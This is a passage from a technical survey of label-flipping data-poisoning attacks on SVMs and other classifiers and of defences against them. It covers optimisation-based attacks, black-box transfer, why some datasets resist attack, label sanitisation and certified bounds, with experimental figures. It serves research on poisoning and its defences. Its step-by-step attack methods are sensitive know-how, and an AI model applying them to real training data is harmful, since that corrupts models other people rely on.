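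$$z_i\Big(\sum_jk(x_i,x_j)z_j\alpha_j+b\Big)=1\ \text{ whenever }\ 0<\alpha_i<C,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_jz_j\alpha_j=0.$$

If a label changes by a tiny amount, examples with $\alpha_i=0$ or $\alpha_i=C$ normally keep those weights. The remaining weights and $b$ must change so that both equations still hold. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system for those changes, with one unknown for each example on the edge of the margin and one for $b$. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used the same technique in 2012 to craft the inputs of injected training points.

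After each gradient step, alfa-cr retrains the SVM, since some examples may have moved into or out of the margin. It keeps the best real-valued labels found so far. At regular intervals it raises the number of actual flips by one and flips the labels that have moved furthest from their original values.

The equations imply two limitations that the paper doesn't discuss. If $\alpha_i=0$, the gradient with respect to $z_i$ is zero, so alfa-cr initially doesn't change the labels of examples that the SVM classifies confidently, which are the ones alfa flips first. A fractional label can also have the opposite effect to a flip. With the five examples on a line from the first section and $C=1$, lowering the label at $x=1$ from 1 to 0.5 forces the SVM to give that input a score of 2 instead of 1, and the boundary moves left, from $-0.5$ to $-1$. Flipping the label to $-1$ moves the boundary right,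 to 1.

The attack alfa-tilt reuses the 2011 heuristic but judges each candidate set of flips by the angle between the clean weight vector $w$ and the new one $w'$, whose cosine is

$$\frac{\langle w',w\rangle}{\|w'\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Kernel values are enough to compute this tilt, even for a curved boundary. The paper's formula maximises the cosine, which would give the smallest tilt, but the text makes clear that the attack seeks the largest. The reasoning behind the attack assumes that the data are spread uniformly. For boundaries through the centre of a uniformly filled ball, a tilt of $\theta$ changes the prediction on a share $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, so 18 degrees would affect 10%. Real data are rarely so uniform, and a large tilt through an empty region may change few predictions.

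The search for correlated clusters starts from randomly chosen single flips and builds them into larger sets, called clusters. For each cluster, it tries a random selection of one-label changes. Instead of relying on a proxy, it retrains the SVM after each change and counts the training inputs that the SVM misclassifies relative to their original labels. It then adds the most damaging new cluster to its collection and discards the least damaging one. If a cluster exceeds the budget, the search reverses one of its flips. This method can find flips that do little damage alone but a lot in combination, which ranking labels individually would miss.

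Each new cluster requires retraining about $r$ SVMs, and the search runs for at least $r$ iterations, so a budget of $r = 100$ flips requires roughly 10,000 trainings or more.

### Errors on synthetic data

Most of these experiments compare a linear kernel with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$. The RBF similarity of two inputs is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, the SVM's boundary can therefore bend around small groups of examples.

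Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested two patterns of points in the plane, one that a straight line separates and one that a parabola separates. They used 200 training examples, 20 flips (10%) and 800 test examples. For comparison, they also flipped the labels furthest from the boundary, the labels nearest to it, and random labels. The resulting test errors, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Straight pattern, linear kernel | Straight pattern, RBF kernel | Parabolic pattern, RBF kernel |
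|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Nearest first | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Furthest first | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| alfa | 4.9 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| alfa-cr | 8.0 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| alfa-tilt | 5.1 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Correlated clusters | 10.0 | 11.9 | 21.8 |

The random flips were the best of ten draws, so they were somewhat stronger than a single draw. With a linear kernel, alfa and alfa-tilt did slightly less damage than random flips. The four designed attacks did far more damage with an RBF kernel, but none was best throughout. With a linear kernel on the parabolic pattern, the error was already 25.5% without any flips, and no attack raised it above 27.5%.

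Theorists had earlier recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF, whose values never exceed 1, as protection against contaminated training data. Bounding the kernel limits how much an attacker gains by moving an input far away. But a label-flipping attacker doesn't move inputs, and the RBF kernel's flexible decision boundary lets each false label do more damage locally.

The 2012 experiments used the same kinds of pattern, with 100 training examples and 20 flipped labels. With an RBF kernel, alfa raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4% on the straight pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the parabolic one. Random flips raised it to 4.0% and 9.4%. With a linear kernel on the straight pattern, alfa raised the error from 1.8% to 21.8%, and random flips raised it to 1.9%.

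### Errors on real data

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also used ten public datasets and counted the flips needed to bring the test error to 50%, which is no better than guessing because the classes were balanced. The following percentages of flipped labels are for five of the datasets, with 200 training examples each and averages over 60 repetitions:

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest first | Linear: alfa | RBF: random | RBF: furthest first | RBF: alfa |
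|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The authors write that alfa needs fewer flips than the other strategies with either kernel. Their figures support this for the RBF kernel, where alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets at this size. With a linear kernel, flipping the furthest examples first beat alfa on four of the ten datasets and tied on a fifth, and on dna random flips did better than both. Since alfa's first round is nearly the same as furthest-first flipping, it isn't surprising that the two perform similarly against a linear boundary.

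The very small percentages for the RBF kernel should be interpreted cautiously. On covtype with only 100 training examples, flipping 2.5% of the labels at random was enough to reach 50% error. A classifier that fails after two or three random flips was probably close to guessing already. The vulnerability also shrinks as the dataset grows. On seismic, alfa needed to flip 4.3% of the labels with 100 examples, 7.4% with 200 and 9.6% with 300. These experiments don't show where this trend ends, and 300 examples is a very small training set.

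The 2015 experiments are a better test because Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose $C$ and the kernel width by cross-validation. They used 500 training examples from each of five datasets: dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice. With 20% of the labels flipped, their four attacks raised the error to almost 50%, whereas random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. These figures summarize results across datasets and kernels, but furthest-first flips again did rather well against linear SVMs. The correlated-clusters attack was the strongest overall and came close to 50% error on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel. On acoustic and ijcnn1, alfa and alfa-tilt did about as much damage with far less computation.

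Flipping a smaller share of the labels can also do damage. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite Zhang and Yang's result that linear SVMs degrade significantly when 5% of the labels are flipped.

### Knowledge, costs and classes

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work, so it is unclear how much these attacks depend on full knowledge of the data and the learner. Furthest-first flipping works well against linear SVMs and requires only the distances to the clean boundary, which an attacker could estimate from similar data. This suggests that full knowledge isn't necessary, at least in the linear case. Against an RBF kernel, furthest-first flips are much weaker than alfa, so approximate knowledge may be less useful there.

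The 2012 formulation allows a different cost $c_i$ for each flip, but its experiments set every cost to 1. With unequal costs, alfa's linear programme favours flips with a high score per unit of cost. If the confident example in the earlier table costs 4 and the one with margin 0.5 costs 1, their scores per unit of cost are 0.75 and 1, so the second becomes the better choice. A spammer who controls one mail account faces an extreme case of unequal costs, because everyone else's labels are out of reach. The attack can still run on the accessible labels, but neither paper measured how much damage it would do.

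The restriction to two classes is more basic. With ten classes, each flipped example can take any of nine wrong labels, so any given set of 10 examples can be mislabelled in about 3.5 billion ways. The derivations of alfa and alfa-cr both rely on a flip being a change of sign. *BadLabel* (2023), which extends label flipping to deep networks with many classes, criticises the earlier attacks for covering only simple linear models and binary tasks. The second criticism is fair, but the first overlooks the RBF experiments, in which the boundary was curved.

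### Attacking an unknown learner

Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, relaxed the full-knowledge assumption. Their attacker has the training data but doesn't know which kind of model the victim will train on it. The attacker computes label flips against a substitute model and hopes they also damage the victim's model.

The attacker starts with a target weight vector $w^*$ and searches for label flips that maximise the cosine of the angle between the trained $w$ and $w^*$. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker gets $w^*$ by training a linear classifier on the data with every label flipped. For a targeted attack, the attacker derives $w^*$ from the chosen inputs and the labels the attacker wants for them. In a demonstration on 100 artificial points in the plane, 20 flips brought the decision boundaries of several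 kinds of model very close to an arbitrary target boundary.

To choose the flips, Zhao and colleagues give each label a number between 0 and 1, as in alfa, and use projected gradient ascent. Each round takes a gradient step, brings the numbers back within the budget, flips the labels with the largest values and retrains. The gradient relies on the identity

$$w=\sum_i\alpha_iz_ix_i.$$

They treat the weights $\alpha_i$ as constants, so the derivative of $w$ with respect to $z_i$ is $\alpha_ix_i$. This ignores how the weights change when a label changes, which alfa-cr computes. But each round needs only one ordinary training run, and the method also applies to logistic regression and to the least-squares SVM, which replaces the hinge loss with a squared loss. For RBF kernels, they approximate the kernel with a finite set of features. They ran each attack 50 times from random starts and reported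 the best result.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the attack reduced an SVM's accuracy on the W8a dataset from 90% to 30% and did more damage than alfa or random flips. But Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the training inputs, so the results don't show how much the error on new inputs rises.

They then tried five substitutes against eight types of victim, again with 30% flips. Some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

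| Dataset | Substitute | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Linear SVM | 45 | 47 | 55 |
| Spambase | RBF SVM | 83 | 81 | 54 |
| Skin | Linear SVM | 56 | 59 | 58 |
| Skin | RBF SVM | 94 | 90 | 38 |

Flips chosen against a linear SVM worked on all three victims, but flips chosen against an RBF SVM had little effect on linear victims. One likely reason is that an RBF attack can exploit small local groups of false labels, which a straight boundary mostly can't fit. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model would therefore do better with a linear substitute.

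The victims also included decision trees, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input like the training examples closest to it. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was almost always about 70%, whichever substitute the attacker used. This may not be a useful measure of the attack if Zhao and colleagues tested on the training inputs too, as their definition of the test data suggests. When 30% of the training labels are flipped, a classifier that memorises them still matches the original labels on 70% of the training inputs.

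### Why some datasets resist

The 2012 figures varied a lot between datasets. With a linear kernel and 200 examples, alfa had to flip 17.3% of the labels to reach 50% error on acoustic and 44.2% on dna. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the cause of such differences. Their attack also targets a linear SVM, but it adds crafted examples to the training set instead of flipping existing labels.

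With added examples equal to 3% of the training set, the best known attacks of this type raised error by 31.9 percentage points on the Enron spam dataset. On handwritten digits, they raised it by 2.4 points for telling 1 from 7 and 6.6 points for telling 4 from 9. Error before the attack did not predict the damage. On Adult, a census dataset, error started at 21.5% and rose by only 3.2 points, while on a version of Enron without its borderline emails, it started at 0.2% and rose by 33.1 points.

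Three quantities, measured along the clean weight vector $w$, explain much of this variation: the distance between the two class averages, the spread within each class, and the width of the region in which the attacker may place examples. Datasets resist attack when the distance is large compared with both the spread and the width. For the digits 1 and 7, the distance was 6.25 standard deviations and about a quarter of the permitted width. For Enron, it was 1.18 standard deviations and about a hundredth of the width.

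Suya and colleagues derived the optimal attack on a simplified linear classifier for two Gaussian classes on a line. If added examples must lie between $-u$ and $u$ and the positive class is on the right, the attacker puts each one at either end with the wrong label, positive at $-u$ or negative at $u$, because these points cause the largest hinge loss. If $u$ is large enough, the attack reverses the classifier's direction and makes it misclassify most inputs. Otherwise the attack only shifts the boundary, which causes few errors if the classes are narrow and far apart. Furthest-first flipping is the nearest equivalent for an attacker who can't create inputs, because it puts wrong labels on the most extreme examples in the dataset.

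For general data, they prove an upper limit on the poisoned error by comparing the poisoned classifier with the clean one. Their reasoning can be adapted to label flips. Training minimises the SVM's objective, so on the flipped labels the poisoned SVM's objective is no higher than the clean SVM's would be. Every prediction that disagrees with its training label has a hinge loss of at least 1. Judged by the honest labels, the number of training inputs that the poisoned SVM misclassifies is therefore at most

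$$r+\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i^0+\sum_{i\text{ flipped}}(\xi_i^1-\xi_i^0)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2C},$$

where $w$ and the losses $\xi_i$ belong to the clean SVM. The second sum is the total of the scores from alfa's first round. If the attacker flips 5% of the labels and no example has a margin above 2, each score is at most 3. The flips can then add at most 20 percentage points to the limit, 5 from the first term and 15 from the scores. Examples far beyond the margin make the limit looser, and they are also the ones that alfa tries first.

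This difference between flipping labels and adding examples probably matters most for Enron, where the permitted region is about a hundred times as wide as the distance between the class averages. An attacker who adds emails can place them at the edges of that region, but one who flips labels can use those positions only if real emails already occupy them. The 31.9-point increase may therefore overstate the effect of flipping the same number of labels.

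Suya and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, and that their measures don't predict the exact damage from an optimal attack. The measures also depend on how the inputs are represented. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships using features from several image networks, some deeper or trained for longer than others. Better features increased the separation and reduced the damage, with a correlation of $-0.98$ between the increase in error and each of the two ratios. The image networks were trained on clean data.

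## Early defences without guarantees

Flipped labels damage an SVM most when a few of them carry much of the weight that determines the boundary. The first defences either spread that weight over more training examples or corrected suspicious labels before training. They were tested against particular attacks, with no proven limit on the damage other attacks could do.

### Correcting the kernel for random flips

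The kernel correction that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in 2011 assumes that each label flips independently with probability $m$. In the objective of the SVM's dual problem, labels appear only as products $y_iy_j$. For two different examples, the product keeps its sign if both labels flip or neither does, and changes sign if only one does. On average, flipping therefore multiplies the product by

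$$(1-m)^2+m^2-2m(1-m)=(1-2m)^2.$$

For $i=j$ the product is always 1. The defender therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by $\rho=(1-2m)^2$, leaves the diagonal as it is and trains as usual. At $m=0.1$, the factor is 0.64. The corrected objective is

$$\tfrac12\,\rho\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_iy_j\,k(x_i,x_j)+\tfrac12(1-\rho)\sum_i\alpha_i^2\,k(x_i,x_i)-\sum_i\alpha_i.$$

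The new middle term penalises the square of each weight. If the diagonal entries are equal, as they are for an RBF kernel, one weight of 2 is penalised twice as much as two weights of 1. The factor $\rho$ also shrinks training examples' contributions to each other's scores, so examples that used to lie outside the margin can fall inside it and become support vectors.

In the five-example dataset from the first section, with $C$ of at least 2, flipping the label at $x=1$ raises that example's weight from $2/9$ to 2, a factor of nine. With the correction at $m=0.1$, the same flip raises it from 0.29 to 1.16, a factor of four.

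At the extreme of $m=0.5$, the off-diagonal entries are zero. With an RBF kernel, balanced classes and $C$ of at least 1, every example gets a weight of exactly 1. The classifier adds up a new input's similarities to the positive examples and subtracts its similarities to the negative ones. No single example can dominate, but the SVM no longer learns which examples matter for separating the classes, so a large $m$ can reduce accuracy on clean data.

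The defender also has to choose $m$, ideally from a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong. An attacker's flips aren't independent. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the 2011 paper itself shows that adversarially chosen flips can poison even robustly trained learners.

### Limiting the largest weight

Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, penalise only the largest weight. Their classifier is $g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_ik(x,x_i)+b$, where each $\alpha_i$ may now be positive or negative, and training solves

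$$\min_{\alpha,b}\ \max_i|\alpha_i|+C\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_ig(x_i)).$$

The penalty is the same for one example with a weight of 1 as for sixty examples with weights of 1 each. Training can therefore use many examples without increasing the penalty, but making any one of them more influential than the rest is heavily penalised. The training problem is a linear programme, and it also works with similarity measures that are not valid kernels for an ordinary SVM.

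The theoretical motivation comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who showed that training an SVM-like classifier against the worst small changes to its inputs is equivalent to training it with a suitable penalty on its weights. If the changes are sparse, the matching penalty is the infinity norm, the largest absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues argue that a few label flips are sparse too, because they affect few training examples. But the theorem covers changes to inputs, and flipping a label in the hinge loss has the same effect as reversing the sign of the example's whole score, which is not a small or sparse change to its input. The theorem therefore makes the design plausible but does not prove that it resists label flips.

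Their clearest numbers come from two Gaussian classes in the plane, with 60 training examples and 40 test examples. They flipped 18 training labels (30%) with alfa-tilt, the attack that tries to rotate the SVM's boundary as far as possible. The comparison included a least-squares SVM, whose squared loss gives every example some weight:

| Classifier | Test error, no flips (%) | Test error, 30% flips (%) |
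|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 3 | 60 |
| SVM with kernel correction | 5 | 48 |
| Least-squares SVM | 3 | 38 |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3 | 15 |

The kernel correction lowered clean accuracy by 2 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by 12. With 40 test examples, the loss in clean accuracy amounts to one additional mistake. The correction was also set for far fewer flips than the attack made. Demontis and colleagues used $S=0.1$ and define $S$ as $m(1-m)$, which corresponds to about 11% random flips. Their later experiments include $S=0.5$, which is impossible under that definition because $m(1-m)$ never exceeds 0.25. If they meant $4m(1-m)$, the setting in the table corresponds to only about 2.6% flips.

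The infinity-norm SVM did much better, but the settings differed here as well, with $C$ set to 1 for the first two classifiers and 0.01 for the other two. Since $C$ weighs the losses against a different penalty in each method, it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the infinity norm.

The experiments on real data are more convincing. They used six small public datasets, including ionosphere, heart and sonar, with five random splits each, up to 50% of labels flipped and four values of $C$. The infinity-norm and least-squares SVMs did best at low $C$. The best classifier at other settings depended on the dataset, but Demontis and colleagues conclude that the infinity-norm SVM was the most secure overall. It also had the highest accuracy under alfa-tilt on a malware dataset of about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files. The researchers represented each file by how often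 it called each of 736 JavaScript functions.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Label sanitisation tries to repair the training set itself. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, reasoned that an aggressive attacker flips labels far from the boundary, where the surrounding examples mostly have the honest label. Their procedure has two settings, a number of neighbours $k$ and a threshold $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1:

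1. For each training example, find the $k$ nearest other examples.
2. Find the most common label among them and the share of neighbours that have it.
3. If that share is at least $\eta$, give the example that label. Otherwise keep its label.

The defender can repeat this until no label changes. Paudice and colleagues used two classes and $\eta=0.5$ in their main experiments, and with these settings the condition in step 3 always holds. The procedure then replaces every training label with the prediction of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the final model never trains on the original labels directly.

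They tested it on a linear classifier with the hinge loss, using BreastCancer, Spambase and the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. Each of ten random splits used 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. Their greedy attack tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time and keeps the flip that causes the highest loss on separate data. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels this way requires training the classifier 1,810 times.

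With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on BreastCancer, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. After sanitisation, it was close to the clean error on BreastCancer and Spambase and very slightly higher on MNIST. Without an attack, sanitisation made the classifier slightly worse. On BreastCancer, a larger $k$ helped when the attacker flipped many labels, and a smaller $k$ was slightly better when few or none were flipped. Raising $\eta$ made the defence less effective, because it then changed fewer labels.

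Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using the validation set, which the attacker couldn't alter. They consider a small trusted dataset reasonable for many applications, and it may well be, but in these experiments the trusted set was as large as the training set. A defender with 100 trusted labels could have trained on those alone and probably got about the same error as the undefended classifier before the attack. The experiments don't show how well the defence works when trusted data are much scarcer than training data.

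### When an honest label is in the minority

The procedure can't distinguish a flipped label from a correct but unusual one. Suppose a single feature describes ten emails. The legitimate emails are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four spam emails are at 9, 10, 11 and 12. The tenth email, at 3.4, is spam that resembles legitimate mail. An attacker relabels the spam at 11 as legitimate, and the defender uses $k=3$ and $\eta=0.6$.

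The three nearest neighbours of the email at 11 are all labelled spam, so the procedure restores its true label. The three nearest neighbours of the email at 3.4 are all legitimate, so the procedure wrongly relabels it as legitimate. The training set therefore still has one false label after sanitisation. If the attacker had flipped no labels, sanitisation would have added a false label to a training set that had none.

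Paudice and colleagues expect the relabelling of honest examples to affect both classes about equally and therefore to do little harm. That is plausible where two large classes overlap, but not for a rare subgroup. With $k=10$ and $\eta=0.5$, the defence relabels a tight group of up to five honest examples surrounded by the other class, because at most four of each example's ten neighbours share its label, but it leaves a group of seven unchanged.

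Groups of flipped labels can survive by the same arithmetic. If the attacker relabels the spam emails at 10, 11 and 12 as legitimate, each has two neighbours with the same false label, so all three labels survive. The defence also relabels the remaining spam email at 9, because its three neighbours are now labelled legitimate, which leaves all four emails mislabelled. If the attacker flips only 10 and 11, the defence corrects both but relabels 9 and 12 as legitimate. When all labels change simultaneously, the next pass reverses these four changes, and the labels keep alternating as the procedure is repeated.

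### Attackers who know the defence

Paudice and colleagues left to future work attackers who try to avoid detection or coordinate their flips. In the same year, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied such attackers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, but had them insert new examples rather than change existing labels. Their attacker adds examples equal to 3% of the training set and controls both inputs and labels. The defender discards the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains a linear SVM on the rest. The attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever of five anomaly detectors the defender used.

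Koh and colleagues concentrate the added examples in a few places, so that each has close neighbours and looks normal, and search only among points that the detectors accept. They prove that, for a two-class SVM, one location per class can have the same effect as any larger collection of added points, provided that the region the detector accepts is fixed and convex for each class. Two of their three attacks also use label flips, but only for planning. In these, they train a "decoy" classifier on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels, then craft inputs that pull the defender's SVM towards the decoy.

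These results say little about flips alone. Two of the five detectors don't use labels at all:

| Detector | Examples it discards | Can flipping an example's label change its own score? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Far from the average of their class | Yes |
| Slab | Far from that average along the line between the two class averages | Yes |
| Loss | Poorly fitted by a first model trained on all the data | Yes |
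| SVD | Far from the main directions in which the inputs vary | No |
| Nearest neighbours | Far from their fifth nearest neighbour | No |

The nearest-neighbour detector in this table discards isolated inputs and doesn't change labels. It is therefore different from the procedure of Paudice and colleagues, which the paper did not test. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) criticises common sanitisation defences for assuming that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. Label-flipped examples completely violate that assumption when a detector looks only at inputs, because their inputs are clean.

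Koh and colleagues tested the label-flip variant from the first section, which adds flipped test examples to the training set. This attack, adapted from the 2012 method behind alfa, was much less effective than their others. They infer that an attacker seems to need control over the inputs to do a lot of damage with few examples once the defender sanitises the data. The result suggests that flips are easier to defend against, but the test only approximates label flipping because it adds false labels without replacing true ones.

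Attackers limited to flips can still adapt. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) defines such an attacker for backdoors that rely on false labels alone. The defender scores each label by comparing it with those of nearby examples, and the attacker knows the scoring rule and its threshold. The attacker chooses a set $S$ of $N$ flips that solves

$$\max_S\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{margin}(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{score}(i)\le\tau\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

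Here $\mathrm{margin}(i)$ is the value of flip $i$ to an attacker who ignores the defence, and $\tau$ is the highest suspicion score the attacker accepts. At $\tau=1$ the constraint has no effect, and lowering $\tau$ forces the attacker towards less suspicious flips. Flips close together lower one another's scores, as in the email example. This attacker chooses which labels to flip but not the new labels. An attacker who chose both could do more damage, so even these tests may overstate how well the defence works.

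At $\eta=0.5$, the procedure of Paudice and colleagues is a nearest-neighbour classifier, so flips that make such a classifier err also put false labels in the sanitised training set. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an approximation algorithm for choosing such flips, with provable guarantees for the attacker.

### What sanitisation still achieves

A defender can reply that sanitisation limits an attacker even when it doesn't stop the attack. With the slab detector in place, one of Koh and colleagues' three attacks, the influence attack, barely changed the error on the digits 1 and 7. Without the detector, adding just 1% of examples raised the error from 0.7% to 4%. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had earlier proved that the L2 and slab detectors together protect this dataset against small numbers of inserted examples, but they found no such protection for Enron or IMDB.

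The attacks also depend on the attacker knowing the defender's training method. When the defender made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, the loss detector, unlike the others, greatly reduced the damage from all three attacks. The 24% error on Enron is for an attacker with detailed knowledge, but a defender can't count on the attacker guessing wrong.

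Against label flips, the nearest-neighbour procedure also removes some of the attacker's best options. It easily corrects isolated flips deep inside the other class, so the attacker must flip groups of labels or choose labels near the boundary. Labels near the boundary can be poor targets. On the straight pattern in the 2015 experiments, flipping them damaged a linear SVM less than random flips did. Groups are the more serious problem, especially when the attacker has a large flip budget.

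Spreading weight through stronger regularisation is less reliable against inserted examples. With the L2 detector, Koh and colleagues found that error under attack generally rose as regularisation increased, because the SVM could no longer fit both the clean and the poisoned data well. In tests by Demontis and colleagues, however, the two most robust classifiers did best with strong regularisation. The difference may come from the attacks, the datasets or the penalties, so neither result gives a general rule for choosing $C$.

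All three defences need access to the data. The two modified SVMs use the similarity of every pair of training examples, and the nearest-neighbour procedure uses the distances between examples, their labels and a trusted validation set. A server in federated averaging has none of this information about its clients' data.

None of the three defences limits the error that a given number of flips can cause. Paudice and colleagues show that their procedure nearly undoes one particular set of 20 flips out of 100, but a different set of 20 may get past it. Testing more attacks can expose such weaknesses but can't rule them out. Koh and colleagues therefore regard provable security against a clearly defined attacker as the gold standard.

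## Certified defences, 2017 to 2022

A certified defence can limit the average test loss under any attack within a budget, or it can certify each prediction separately. Certificates for the predictions on a test set also limit the average error, but a limit on the average error doesn't necessarily certify any individual prediction. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) give an example with two test inputs in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. If an attacker can change either prediction but not both at once, accuracy stays at 50% or more, but neither prediction can be certified.

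### A limit on the average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived an upper bound on the average loss of SVMs. Their attacker sees $n$ clean examples $D_c$ and adds $\epsilon n$ more, with any inputs and labels. The defender discards everything outside a feasible set $F$, such as examples too far from their class mean, and trains on the rest by minimising the hinge loss.

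As in the earlier limit for label flips, the argument compares the trained classifier $\hat\theta$ with any fixed classifier $\theta$. Training minimises the total loss on the clean and added examples, and losses are never negative, so the total for $\theta$ also limits the loss of $\hat\theta$ on the clean examples alone:

$$\frac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c)\ \le\ \frac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

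The right-hand side doesn't depend on which examples the attacker adds. Suppose some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in $F$. Adding 30% poisoned examples then can't raise the average clean loss above $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of the clean examples are misclassified.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit. At each step their algorithm finds the feasible point that the current $\theta$ fits worst, and these points form a candidate attack. For a convex loss and a fixed feasible set, the damage from this attack approaches the limit as the dataset grows, so the defender also learns how tight the limit is.

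"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (2017) certifies that an attacker who adds 30% more training examples can cause an error of at most 7% on the digits 1 and 7 and 10% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs. The paper's own attacks caused at most 4% error against this defence, which assumes that the defender knows the true class averages. A defender who estimates the averages from the poisoned data is much weaker, because the attacker can shift those estimates. The error on the digits then reached 40%.

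The limit is approximate because it assumes that training and test loss are close and that discarding unusual clean examples changes little. Computing it requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence before using it. The limit does not hold for non-convex losses, where an attacker could lead training into a bad local minimum and $\hat\theta$ would no longer have the lowest total loss.

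The attack closest to label flipping was a baseline that adds copies of clean examples with the opposite label. It did little damage once the defender removed outliers.

### Randomising the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, describe their method as the first to certify individual predictions against any kind of data poisoning. Randomised smoothing already existed as a protection against altered test inputs. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the majority prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved the noise to the training labels:

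1. Flip each training label independently with probability $q<1/2$.
2. Train a classifier on the noisy labels and classify the test input.
3. Over all possible random flips, predict the class that wins most often. Its share of the vote is $p$.

The noise partly hides the attacker's flips. If the attacker flips a label, its noisy version matches the original label with probability $q$ instead of $1-q$, and these probabilities are nearly equal when $q$ is close to one half. The noisy versions of the other labels have the same distribution as before the attack.

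The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For one flipped label it is

$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}+q\log\frac{q}{1-q}=(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

and because the noise is independent for each label, $r$ flips give $r$ times as much.

Training and predicting turn a whole list of noisy labels into a single class. By a standard theorem, no such processing can increase the KL divergence. To change the prediction, the attacker has to bring the winner's share down from $p$ to one half. The KL divergence between an even vote and a vote of $p$ to $1-p$ is

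$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{2p}+\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{2(1-p)}=-\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

The attack therefore cannot succeed as long as $r$ flips supply no more divergence than that. Rearranged, the condition is

$$r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $p=0.99$ and $q=0.4$, the numerator is $-3.23$ and the denominator is $-0.162$. Their ratio is 19.9, so the certified radius is 19 flips.

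With the same 99% vote, the radius would be 4 flips at $q=0.3$ and 80 at $q=0.45$. However, more noise makes the classifiers trained on different noisy copies disagree more often, which lowers $p$ and can also lower accuracy.

This closed form is also looser than necessary. The exact worst case depends only on how many of the attacker's $r$ flips survive the noise, so a computer can find it by counting. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that the exact bound certifies about twice as many flips, although it can require heavy precomputation. In the example above, the exact bound raises the radius from 19 to a little over 30.

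A defender has to compute $p$ from the labels at hand, which may already include flipped ones, but the certificate still works. If the radius is 19 and the attacker flipped at most 19 labels, then the original labels are within the radius, and training on them would have given the same prediction, though that prediction can still be wrong.

### Smoothing without retraining

Carried out literally, this procedure requires training a new model for every random draw of the labels, and it gives the defender only an estimate of $p$. If 100 networks trained on different noisy labels all made the same prediction for a test input, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 93.3%. At $q=0.4$, the closed form would then certify 8 flips.

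Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems with a least-squares classifier. Let $h(x)$ be a list of features that describes the input $x$, let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the features of the training inputs, and let the labels $y$ be 0 or 1. The score of a test input $x$ is then

$$\alpha^\top y,\qquad \alpha=X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}h(x)^\top,$$

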